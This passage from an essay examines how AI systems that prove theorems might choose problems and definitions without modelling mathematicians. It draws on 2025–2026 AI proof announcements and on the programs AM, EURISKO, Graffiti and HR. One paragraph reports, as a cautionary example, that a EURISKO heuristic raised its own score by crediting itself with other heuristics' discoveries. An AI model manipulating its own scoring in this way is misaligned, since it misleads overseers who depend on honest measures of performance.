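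However, a good definition can help machines as well as people, because it lets anyone with limited time and memory do more. The Legendre symbol, for example, replaces a tedious search with a two-line calculation for any reasoner that would otherwise have to do the search. A system could learn to value such concepts by noticing what makes its own work easier, without modelling mathematicians. But its limits would differ from ours, so it might accept a definition that takes forty pages to state. Its definitions could then be excellent by its own standards but impossible for people to read.

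## Leaving the choice of problems to people

The simplest way to avoid modelling mathematicians is to let them choose the problems and use the system only for proving. Most of the well-known AI results of 2025 and 2026 came about in roughly this way.

### What a list of problems records

When Hilbert presented his twenty-three problems in 1900, he said a good problem should be clear enough to explain to a stranger in the street, and hard enough to tempt people without being hopeless. Applying these conditions takes a judgement about people that nobody can fully write down, but a machine working through the list doesn't need to make it, because Hilbert already has.

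In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was already part of Hilbert's eighth problem, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The two lists are hardly independent evidence of its importance, since the people who chose the Clay problems knew Hilbert's list well.

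The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in his papers and letters. He often offered money for a solution, from $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for problems he considered important or difficult. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started collecting the questions in early 2023 for his own use. When Erdős had stated a problem vaguely, Bloom worked out its most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Bloom's website lists 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

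Lists like these seldom include the reasons for choosing each problem. In an interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. The formal statement of the hypothesis doesn't include that expectation. If a system proved it by an enormous calculation that taught nobody anything, it would solve the listed problem without providing the new ideas mathematicians hoped for.

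Even a problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

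### The Erdős problems and First Proof

Bloom's list suited AI laboratories for reasons that had little to do with how interesting the problems were. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the laboratories realised they could use a single public collection as a benchmark. Most of the problems are also in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well.

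In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom had marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team resolved 9 of 353 problems, or about 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. This team attempted only problems that someone had already written out in formal logic, so its selection depended partly on which problems people had formalised.

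Much of the early progress came from outside the laboratories. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems. Their first apparent success was on Problem 333, but a few hours later another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

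The pair noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. This casts doubt on the hope that a prover given a problem will deal only with the mathematics. GPT-5.2 is a general chatbot trained on human writing, and its performance depended on what the prompt implied about other people's progress, which has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

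The most important result from the list came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced a solution to the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. With four points, the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two unit equilateral triangles sharing a side give five. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, for large n, a suitably scaled square grid comes close to the largest possible count, and mathematicians generally believed him. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that do better, using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

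Human mathematicians substantially improved the model's result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, then recognised that its technique might be useful beyond the question the model had been given, and used related techniques on another conjecture of Erdős's. That conjecture says that for any finite set of numbers, either the set of all sums of two members or the set of all products of two members must be large. They found sets of real numbers for which both are smaller than expected.

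On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances. It had chosen problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, a rule that anyone could apply by looking at publication dates. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments, and its staff with helping to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. The company put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but, as the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out, didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

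Leading experts set First Proof's ten questions in their own fields and had already answered them. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple had been open for years before that. The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas to the solutions. The technology site The Sociable reports that in the organisers' own test, AI systems confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review. Litt's higher count, mentioned earlier, covers later attempts as well. Because the experts knew that each question had an answer within reach, First Proof tested whether AI could prove results after people had done the hardest part of problem selection.

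### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, said that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI published the results on 6 October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announces them without totals and refers readers to a public repository. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports the repository's figures as 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems.

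The next day OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error. That left 719, the total given in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Later reports give different totals, such as 706 in Understanding AI, perhaps because the collection kept changing.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke the release down further in *On mass-produced math*. The approximate numbers below come from applying their percentages to the 372 families.

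| OpenAI's October 2026 release | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Families of results published | 372 |
| Families claimed as full solutions | about 234 (63%) |
| Families claimed as special cases | about 100 (27%) |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | about 156 (42%) |
| Families that refute a statement by counterexample | 78 (21%) |
| Results on an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems | 90 |

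OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how its staff chose the 4,000 problems. The company said it expanded these evaluations because its models had saturated the existing benchmarks, which suggests that the staff were mainly looking for harder tests. OpenAI also selected among the results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts are the results that the company judged significant enough to publish.

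This makes the success rate hard to interpret. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives the share of problems that led to something published, about 9%. The model may have solved others that OpenAI considered too minor, and about a tenth of the published families claim neither a full solution nor a special case. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45%. Without knowing how hard the problems were in either case, we can't tell whether the model had got worse.

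The top-500 list is a different sort of evidence, because AI systems ranked the problems. The model produced results on 18% of the 500, which suggests, if the ranking is any good, that its successes were not limited to minor problems. But this is not independent confirmation, because language models learn what matters in mathematics from what mathematicians have written, so their ranking is probably in large part a summary of human opinion. OpenAI's procedure also may not have included all 500 problems.

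OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating this as unverified until other people can use the model. By OpenAI's own account there were exceptions, including its work on the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from zeros at the negative even integers, all its zeros have real part 1/2. In October, OpenAI reported that none has a real part above 7/8.

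To see how far apart these two statements are, take the primes below a trillion. There are about 37.6 billion, and the standard formula for estimating their number misses by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If Riemann was right, the error can't be much more than the square root of a trillion, which is a million. With 7/8 in place of 1/2, the corresponding figure is a trillion to the power 7/8, or about 32 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes itself. (The guarantee becomes more useful for larger numbers.)

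Still, the result astonished number theorists. Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that no one had imagined proving it without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who lists problems has to guess which intermediate results are within reach, and the experts guessed wrong about this one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it. He published about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. Many outlets repeated his joke that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he later apologised for the figure.

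Nobody needed to choose this problem in November 2026, but Alpöge did choose the approach. He wrote that he had been planning for it since he was a student. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the elementary fact that a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting each zero as many times as it repeats. So if we can construct one that has an m-fold zero at every point we want to count, there are at most d/m such points. We can use derivatives to check whether a zero repeats, but whole numbers don't have derivatives.

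According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The required length is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to bound. He expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The timeline Claude compiled of the work covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

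Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement on 21 November. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is the one already named the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other people had then accepted the proof. People had written Mathlib's version of the hypothesis before Claude proved anything, so they supplied both the problem and the exact wording of the theorem Claude had to prove.

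The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but other people still have to explain the ideas in the proof. Alpöge doesn't yet understand the whole proof. He warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

The expert contributed much more to this proof than to the October papers, mostly through taste. Alpöge judged which old argument was worth adapting, and in which setting. We can't say whether Claude would have found the proof from a single prompt, because nobody has reported trying.

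### Whether the systems have shown research taste

A laboratory could show that a system has research taste by letting it pose its own questions and seeing whether mathematicians find the answers useful. OpenAI's October announcement doesn't claim that the company did this. It credits the model with results and describes how staff released them. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge praised OpenAI's "good taste" in mathematics, but the compliment seems to be meant for the company. He wrote that its earlier work had shown him that the Navier–Stokes problem "was going to fall". OpenAI said in September that it had solved this problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about fluids.

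The better evidence for machine taste is in the choice of methods. The model chose to apply algebraic number theory to the unit distance problem, which is a real achievement and the sort of judgement that Gowers argued a strong prover must have. But the problem was fixed in advance, so the model could test whether its choice was good.

In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, several mathematicians said that AI would not be good at building theories, meaning new definitions and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI, was sceptical of this, pointing out that people had said the same about research mathematics. We find this persuasive as a warning against saying "never", though it doesn't show that any system has built a theory that mathematicians want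 to use. Evidence that mathematicians want to use a theory would also come slowly, as it did for the Legendre symbol.

### What the system still chooses

Even when people choose the problem, the AI still makes choices within the proof. Alpöge's code fills 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. One check confirmed that the code had not changed any key definition to make the final statement trivially true. Otherwise, Lean allowed Claude to introduce any definitions and lemmas.

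An AI can choose definitions without modelling mathematicians, because it can judge them by whether they help prove the target. The drawback is that the definitions need only suit the prover, so one that shortens a machine's search may be useless to a person.

This matters more because other papers use the intermediate results. One of the October papers offers a 62-page proof that Matijasevich's theorem about equations in whole numbers also holds for solutions in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the same release, neither yet confirmed. Four other papers in the release cite the result about 7/8.

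If mathematicians accept these results and start asking questions about them, the next list of problems will partly reflect what was convenient for the system. People would still choose the problems, but from a range that the system had helped to shape.

Something similar already happens to the choice of problems. More than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration in June 2026, and The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* reports, among other fears, that AI will draw researchers towards problems that suit the tools, at the expense of others. The laboratories' preference for Bloom's list is a mild example.

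### Human attention as the limit

Once a system proves theorems faster than people can read them, the people choosing the problems limit the pace of the work. Someone reading the Riemann proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would need 197 days to finish.

Length is already a problem at 100 to 200 pages. Bloom complains of papers that long in which an AI system has generated the proof, checked it and written it up, and which no human has read or will read. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI, which became public on the same day as Alpöge's. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, people using AI models had reported problems in it. So machines can take over much of the search for errors, but they are less help to a reader who wants to understand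 the ideas.

A Lean certificate can't always replace a human reader, either. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result with a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarises, found that the two do not correspond, so Lean had not checked the written proof.

After OpenAI sought outside advice on releasing its results, nine mathematicians, including Gowers, formed the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). They take no payment for the work. The group's recommendations, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), draw on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. They begin by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Where a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants the usual treatment, with a preprint, peer review and talks.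 Where nobody understands it yet, AGMAI asks the laboratory to:

- search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas, even if the model found them independently
- have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and standard terminology
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and deposit the work in a scholarly repository that no laboratory controls
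- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- document how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve
- help to pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing it

OpenAI did some of this. It released the number of problems attempted, the average compute per result (about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use), and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it put everything in its own repository on GitHub, a commercial code-hosting site, and did not name the model. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, but Engadget reports that there were none.

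The request for readable papers matters here because a system would need at least a modest model of people to write a good introduction. But AGMAI's wording allows "some other model" to do the rewriting, so a laboratory could keep a mathematics-only prover and give its output to a separate system that knows about readers. The prover would learn nothing about people from this as long as nothing was passed back to it.

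Other mathematicians reject the whole arrangement. Two days after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics declared, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The association, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power. Mathematicians had posed many of these problems in public, but someone who poses a question in a paper is usually inviting colleagues to work on it and explain what they find. If mathematics is for human understanding, as Thurston held, an answer that nobody can follow gives them only part of what they wanted.

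We think the most serious difficulty for this design is that choosing good problems depends on understanding recent answers. Bloom and his colleagues could apply the unit distance technique to sums and products because they had understood it within weeks. Nobody can yet do this with the Riemann proof. If more results arrive that people can't build on, they will choose the next problems knowing less and less about what could be learned from the last ones, and their main advantage over a machine in choosing problems will shrink.

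People may also lose the inclination. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI solves them. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's site, instead takes ideas from language models, simplifies and generalises them, and writes proofs that he says are easier to read than the originals. Yu Deng, another 2026 Fields medallist, expects mathematicians to supply theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details.

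That division of labour could work for a long time, but only as fast as people like van Doorn can digest the results. A laboratory that wanted its prover to run faster would have to let something other than a person choose what it proves next.

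## Letting hand-written rules choose

People can read only so many results before choosing the next problem. But a person could write down what makes a problem worth choosing, and a program could then apply those criteria to more results than anyone could read. Researchers tried this decades before language models existed. Their programs are simple enough that we can trace many of the programs' choices to a particular rule, and sometimes to the programmer's reason for writing it.

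### AM's agenda

Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM for his doctorate at Stanford University. It defines concepts, collects examples of them and looks for patterns in the examples, but it doesn't prove anything (Lenat, 1976, *AM*). It starts with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists, equality and union. Lenat meant these to be concepts that a four-year-old has, so numbers are not among them. It also starts with about 250 rules of thumb, which he called heuristics.

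AM stores each concept as a record with about 25 slots, most of them empty at first. The slots include the concept's definition, examples, more general versions, and a score for its worth. A task is to fill in or check one slot of one concept. Heuristics suggest tasks and attach reasons to them, and the program keeps these tasks on an agenda ordered by priority. It takes the top task, runs the heuristics that apply to it, and repeats. Those heuristics may fill in slots, define new concepts or add tasks to the agenda.

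Each reason has a rating R between 0 and 1,000. The priority of a task is

[√(R₁² + R₂² + …) ÷ 1,000] × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

where A is the worth of the action (such as checking), F is the worth of the slot, and C is the worth of the concept. The program cuts the first bracket down to 1 if it comes out larger. Suppose the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, and it has four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root is about 648, so the first bracket is 0.648. With A = 100, F = 700 and C = 800, the other bracket is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408, which also gives the task about 41 seconds of computing time.

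AM reached numbers through a heuristic for finding looser versions of tests that rarely succeed. In Lenat's illustration, the program compares 244 random pairs of lists and finds only two equal pairs. One looser test is whether two lists have the same length, and this led to the natural numbers and then to arithmetic. AM arrived at multiplication in four different ways, and because these agreed, it gave multiplication a high worth. Running multiplication backwards produced factorisations and divisors.

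Another heuristic is to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. AM found none with no divisors, one with a single divisor, 24 with two and 11 with three. All 11 were squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM estimated the chance of a coincidence at below one in a thousand and raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers primes.

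Soon afterwards AM produced the conjecture that every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It printed a note that unique factorisation might be very useful, and that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless".

### Whose judgement it was

The remark about Goldbach's conjecture came from a heuristic that favours links between a new concept and the operation that produced it. AM had derived primes from division, so the heuristic predicted that conjectures about primes and multiplication would be useful, but not conjectures about primes and addition. Although this rule seems to judge mathematical structure, its result matched the opinion of Lenat, AM's author, who wrote that he "knew" Goldbach's conjecture was useless. Number theorists might have written a different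 rule. They have worked on the conjecture since the eighteenth century, and Hardy and J. E. Littlewood developed one of the field's main techniques partly by attacking it.

Lenat took many of his heuristics from mathematicians' practice and said that heuristics in general are often "compiled hindsight". He added at least one rule for the people watching AM. The program used to drop a topic as soon as another scored slightly higher, and most people who watched it disliked this, so Lenat gave a bonus to tasks on the current topic. The bonus helps people who find it tiring to switch topics, and no mathematical fact requires it.

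When Lenat made the program alternate between the top-scored task on its agenda and a random one, it slowed by only about a factor of two, though it no longer looked rational to the person watching. So most of the judgement was in the heuristics that decided which tasks reached the agenda, rather than in the exact scores.

The rules sometimes led AM to study things Lenat would not have chosen. He thought it was wasting time on numbers with unusually many divisors, because he considered their opposites, the primes, infinitely more valuable. He later developed a small theory of these numbers, then learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. By Lenat's count, AM defined about 200 new concepts. About 130 were defensible, and some two dozen of those were significant. Another sixty or seventy were worthless, including a chain that repeatedly applied the operation "compose" to itself.

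Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance, and that such work gave later researchers little to build on. Unless we know exactly what the rules did, we can't tell whether a discovery came from general advice or from a rule that led almost straight to it.

One of AM's starting concepts, Canonize, shows the difficulty. It takes a loose test and a strict test, and looks for a way to replace each object with a standard one, so that two objects pass the loose test exactly when their replacements pass the strict test. If the loose test is "same length" and the strict test is "equal", Canonize has to replace every list with a standard list of the same length, which is a number written in tally marks. Few four-year-olds have this concept, and a program that starts with it is already close to numbers.

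Lenat replied that he hadn't allowed any heuristic that could help in only one situation. He also gave AM the definitions of points, lines, angles and triangles, without any new heuristics, and it defined congruent and similar triangles. We think this is fairly good evidence that the rules were general, though Lenat ran only one such experiment and judged the results himself. He agreed with Ritchie and Hanna's wider point about how AI researchers report their work. He also said that AM contained about 150 rules, some of them very large, which he had split into more than 240 for the thesis.

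### Why AM stalled

AM's performance got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. It never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation, and Lenat wrote that progress in number theory stopped there. His heuristics about sets and lists were of little use on these subjects, and the program couldn't write useful new ones. Lenat gave the same explanation in a later paper, *EURISKO*.

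In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown recall that having the program explore heuristics, as it already explored sets and numbers, had seemed a straightforward remedy. Lenat built EURISKO, AM's successor, to do this, but it proved much harder than he expected. He and Brown concluded that AM had owed a good deal of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its concepts.

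A short Lisp definition can say that two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the remaining lists are equal. Deleting the condition on the first elements gives a test of whether two lists have the same length, which is the idea AM needed to reach numbers. Small changes to short Lisp definitions often produce sensible mathematics because John McCarthy based the language on mathematicians' notation for functions. Mathematical taste therefore entered AM through its notation, before Lenat wrote any heuristics.

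This also helps to explain the stall, because a random small change is more likely to produce nonsense as definitions grow longer. Heuristics took up pages of Lisp, so changing them at random seldom helped. For EURISKO, Lenat had to design a new representation in which small changes to a heuristic would again produce meaningful results.

EURISKO recorded which heuristics had contributed to valuable discoveries and raised their scores. One heuristic that the program had generated earned a very high score by adding its own name to the record of other heuristics' discoveries. So a system that can alter how its score is worked out may get a high score it doesn't deserve, much like the undeserved approval that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, even if the score has nothing to do with people.

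### Graffiti's filter

Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote a program called Graffiti with a much narrower job. A DIMACS volume on computer-generated conjectures dates it to 1986. Graffiti proposes inequalities between graph invariants. A graph is a set of points called vertices, some of them joined in pairs by edges, and an invariant is a number that depends on how the vertices are connected but not on how we draw the graph.

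Graffiti holds a collection of graphs and the values of many invariants for each. It combines invariants into possible inequalities and checks them against the collection. DeLaVina (2003) describes how the several filters used in early versions led in the 1990s to one that Fajtlowicz called the Dalmatian heuristic. This heuristic keeps an inequality only if it is true for every stored graph and, for at least one of those graphs, gives a sharper bound than all the earlier conjectures.

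For example, suppose we want lower bounds on the independence number of a connected graph, which is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. We take four graphs: a triangle, a path with four vertices, a star whose central vertex is joined to three others, and a ring of five vertices. The star's independence number is 3, because its outer vertices are not joined to each other.

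Two other useful invariants are the average distance and the radius. The distance between two vertices is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, and the average distance is taken over all pairs. Each vertex has a distance to the vertex farthest from it, and the radius is the smallest of these distances. The program considers the candidates below from top to bottom.

| | Triangle | Path | Star | Ring | Result |
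|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | |
| At least 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Keep, since there is nothing earlier to beat |
| At least the radius | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Keep, sharper on the path and ring |
| At least the radius minus 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Reject, never sharper |
| At least half the number of vertices | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Reject, false for the triangle and ring |
| At least the average distance | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Keep, sharper on the star |

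The filter rejects the third candidate, "radius minus 1", even though it is true, because it adds nothing new. Rejecting such candidates removes most of the redundant statements that make the list of all provable statements useless. If the program also drops old conjectures that others match or beat on every graph, it can never hold more lower bounds than it has graphs.

The inequality with the average distance is one of Graffiti's best-known conjectures, and Fan Chung proved it in 1988 for all connected graphs. In our example, the program keeps it only because it improves on the earlier bounds for the star. Suppose the program had first considered the conjecture that the independence number is at least half of one less than the number of vertices. This bound gives 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, which is true for all four graphs and sharper than the earlier bounds on the star. The average distance would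 then only tie on the star, and the program would reject it. But the new conjecture is false in general, because a graph with four vertices and an edge between every pair has independence number 1, while the bound gives 1.5. Once someone adds that graph to the collection, the program drops the false conjecture and accepts the average distance.

Nothing in this filter refers to people, but people still choose the invariants, the stored graphs and the quantity to bound. If Fajtlowicz had included the sum of the decimal digits of the number of edges as an invariant, the filter would have treated it just like the radius. Users of Graffiti.pc, a later program by Ermelinda DeLaVina, can also choose which algebraic operations it may use. People then do the proving, and according to TxGraffiti's *Fajtlowicz's Graffiti*, the original program's results also went through human insight or light postprocessing.

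Mathematicians received Graffiti much better than AM. *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti* (2024) cites 26 works on Graffiti's conjectures in graph theory and another eight on those in mathematical chemistry. Many of the conjectures were wrong. Bollobás and Riordan (1998), in *On some conjectures of Graffiti*, proved one and disproved four. *A Computational Attack on the Conjectures of Graffiti* tested more than 200 on every graph with up to ten vertices (about 12 million graphs) and found new counterexamples.

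Graph theorists could use a false conjecture from Graffiti, since its counterexample improved the next batch. They also already cared about independence numbers and average distances, and could read each conjecture in one line. People had therefore settled what was relevant before the program ran. Graffiti chose well among statements built from terms that people had chosen, but it could not add new terms.

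### HR and the refactorable numbers

Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh wrote HR, a program named after Hardy and Ramanujan, in the late 1990s to invent concepts as well as conjectures. HR applies a small set of production rules, each of which turns existing concepts into a new one. It also looks for patterns in tables of examples, then calls other programs to prove or refute its conjectures.

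Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, built a newer system on the same plan. Its rules can, for example, build the primes from the relation "x times z equals y". A rule called Exists removes z by requiring only that some suitable z exist, which gives "x divides y". A rule called Size then counts the x for each y, which gives the number of divisors. Another rule fixes that count at 2, which leaves the primes. If we instead require the number of divisors of y to divide y, we get a less familiar set of numbers.

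Colton named these the refactorable numbers. The number 8 is refactorable because it has four divisors (1, 2, 4 and 8) and 4 divides 8. So are 9, which has three divisors, and 12, which has six. But 10 is not, because it has four divisors and 4 doesn't divide 10. Up to 20, the refactorable numbers are 1, 2, 8, 9, 12 and 18.

Refactorable numbers have at least one neat property, which is that all the odd ones are squares. If d divides n, so does n/d, and the two differ unless n is the square of d, so only squares have an odd number of divisors. An odd refactorable number is divisible by its number of divisors, which must therefore be odd, so the number is a square.

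The production rules can also build an endless supply of pointless concepts, so HR ranks them by measures of interestingness that its authors wrote. The user sets how much each measure counts. We can work out three of them roughly for the numbers from 1 to 20:

- *Applicability* is the share of the stored examples to which a concept applies. It is 40% for primes, 30% for refactorable numbers and 5% for even primes, a set that AM had wasted time on.
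- *Comprehensibility* is higher when a concept takes fewer production steps to build. Primes do well on this, since we need only count the divisors and fix the count at 2.
- *Novelty* is higher when few other concepts sort the examples in the same way. "Numbers greater than 1 with no divisor between 1 and themselves" would score poorly once HR had primes.

These measures use only definitions and tables, though the preference for short constructions is partly a preference for what a person can take in. They also can't detect the flaw Hardy saw in the theorem about 8712 and 9801. If the programmer includes decimal digits among the starting concepts, "numbers whose digits add up to 10" can score well on all three measures. So HR's developers also exercised taste in choosing its starting concepts.

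Colton published the refactorable numbers as a machine's invention, but it later emerged that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had studied them in 1990 as "tau numbers". The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists them under both names. As with AM and Ramanujan, the program had found a concept that people had already thought worth defining. This is modest evidence in favour of the rules, but we would also expect it from a search that starts with concepts people chose and stays close to them.

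Tsoukalas and colleagues tested HR's measures inside their own system. They listed 180 familiar items of number theory, ending with Goldbach's conjecture, and counted how many a program rediscovered in each run. According to *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?*, a summary of their work, the best of HR's measures was comprehensibility. When the program started with zero, "add one" and equality, it rediscovered an average of 8.2 items using comprehensibility and 4.7 choosing at random. When it started with more arithmetic, the averages were 8.6 and 4.4. Measures found by computer search did better in both cases, with up to 24 items rediscovered in the second.

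HR's rule therefore added almost four concepts a run, but giving it more mathematics to start from barely helped. It still selected whatever was quickest to build, and a richer starting point allows many more quick constructions.

### A person's taste without data on people

For safety purposes, AM, Graffiti and HR contain about as little information about people as we could ask. They have no records of what mathematicians chose and can't predict what a mathematician would say. Apart from details such as Lenat's bonus for staying on topic, their rules are about sets, numbers and graphs. Someone who studied the rules closely could infer a little about the author's taste, but the programs can't.

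Hand-written rules are also easier to inspect than a trained model. Lenat printed all of his in an appendix, where anyone could look for rules about people. But Ritchie and Hanna's complaint limits this advantage. A readable description of a program may not match what the program does, so an inspector would have to read the code.

Hand-written rules substitute poorly for taste, mainly because each captures little of it. Gangloff tested one popular criterion, the length of a proof relative to its statement, against the theorems that Mathlib's contributors list as main results. Within an area, it ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one in about 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another criterion, the number of layers of earlier results beneath a theorem, reached about 73%. Gangloff's full set of weights, fitted to people's selections, reached 78%. A programmer who won't use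 such data has to guess the weights, as Lenat did.

In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat arranged learning programs by how much human guidance they receive, from rote learning up to independent theory formation, and presented AM as an experiment at the independent end. AM worked without guidance only while his original rules remained useful. To take it further, someone would have had to study remainders and exponents, notice what is worth asking about them, and write that down as new rules, then do the same for each new field the program opened up. That person would no longer have to choose every problem, but would still have to understand the new mathematics well enough to have taste in it, which gets harder as a machine's results accumulate.

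## Letting properties of the mathematics choose

Lenat's heuristics stopped helping when AM moved on to numbers, because they were about sets and lists. A criterion that mentions no particular subject wouldn't fail this way. For example, a program could prefer definitions that make everything else shorter, which it could measure by counting symbols, as easily for remainders as for sets. Such scores are intrinsic signals, which a program computes from the mathematics or from its own progress, without data on what people have chosen.

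If a score based on mathematical properties led to mathematics that people recognise as worthwhile, a mathematics-only system could choose problems without modelling mathematicians. But people's choices can still influence the system, for example through the library used to compute the score or the test its designers use to evaluate it.

### Definitions that pay for themselves

Suppose 25 proofs in a library all contain the same pattern of 40 symbols. We could name the pattern, at a cost of 45 symbols for the definition, and then write the name, which takes 2 symbols, wherever the pattern occurred. Each use saves 38 symbols, so the library gets shorter by 25 × 38 − 45 = 905 symbols. If only one proof contained the pattern, the library would get longer by 7 symbols. In general, a definition that costs d symbols and replaces a pattern of length p with a name of length r in n places saves

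n(p − r) − d

This gives a program a reason to reject "a number whose decimal digits add up to 37" without consulting anyone, because the definition takes symbols to state and saves none if no proof uses it.

Which definitions compress a library best depends on what is already in it. If a program had filled the library with a million theorems about equations like 7xⁿ + 22yⁿ = 116zⁿ, a name for that family would save millions of symbols and outrank most of the definitions that mathematicians care about. Compression shows what is useful for a given body of mathematics, so someone still has to decide which body to compress.

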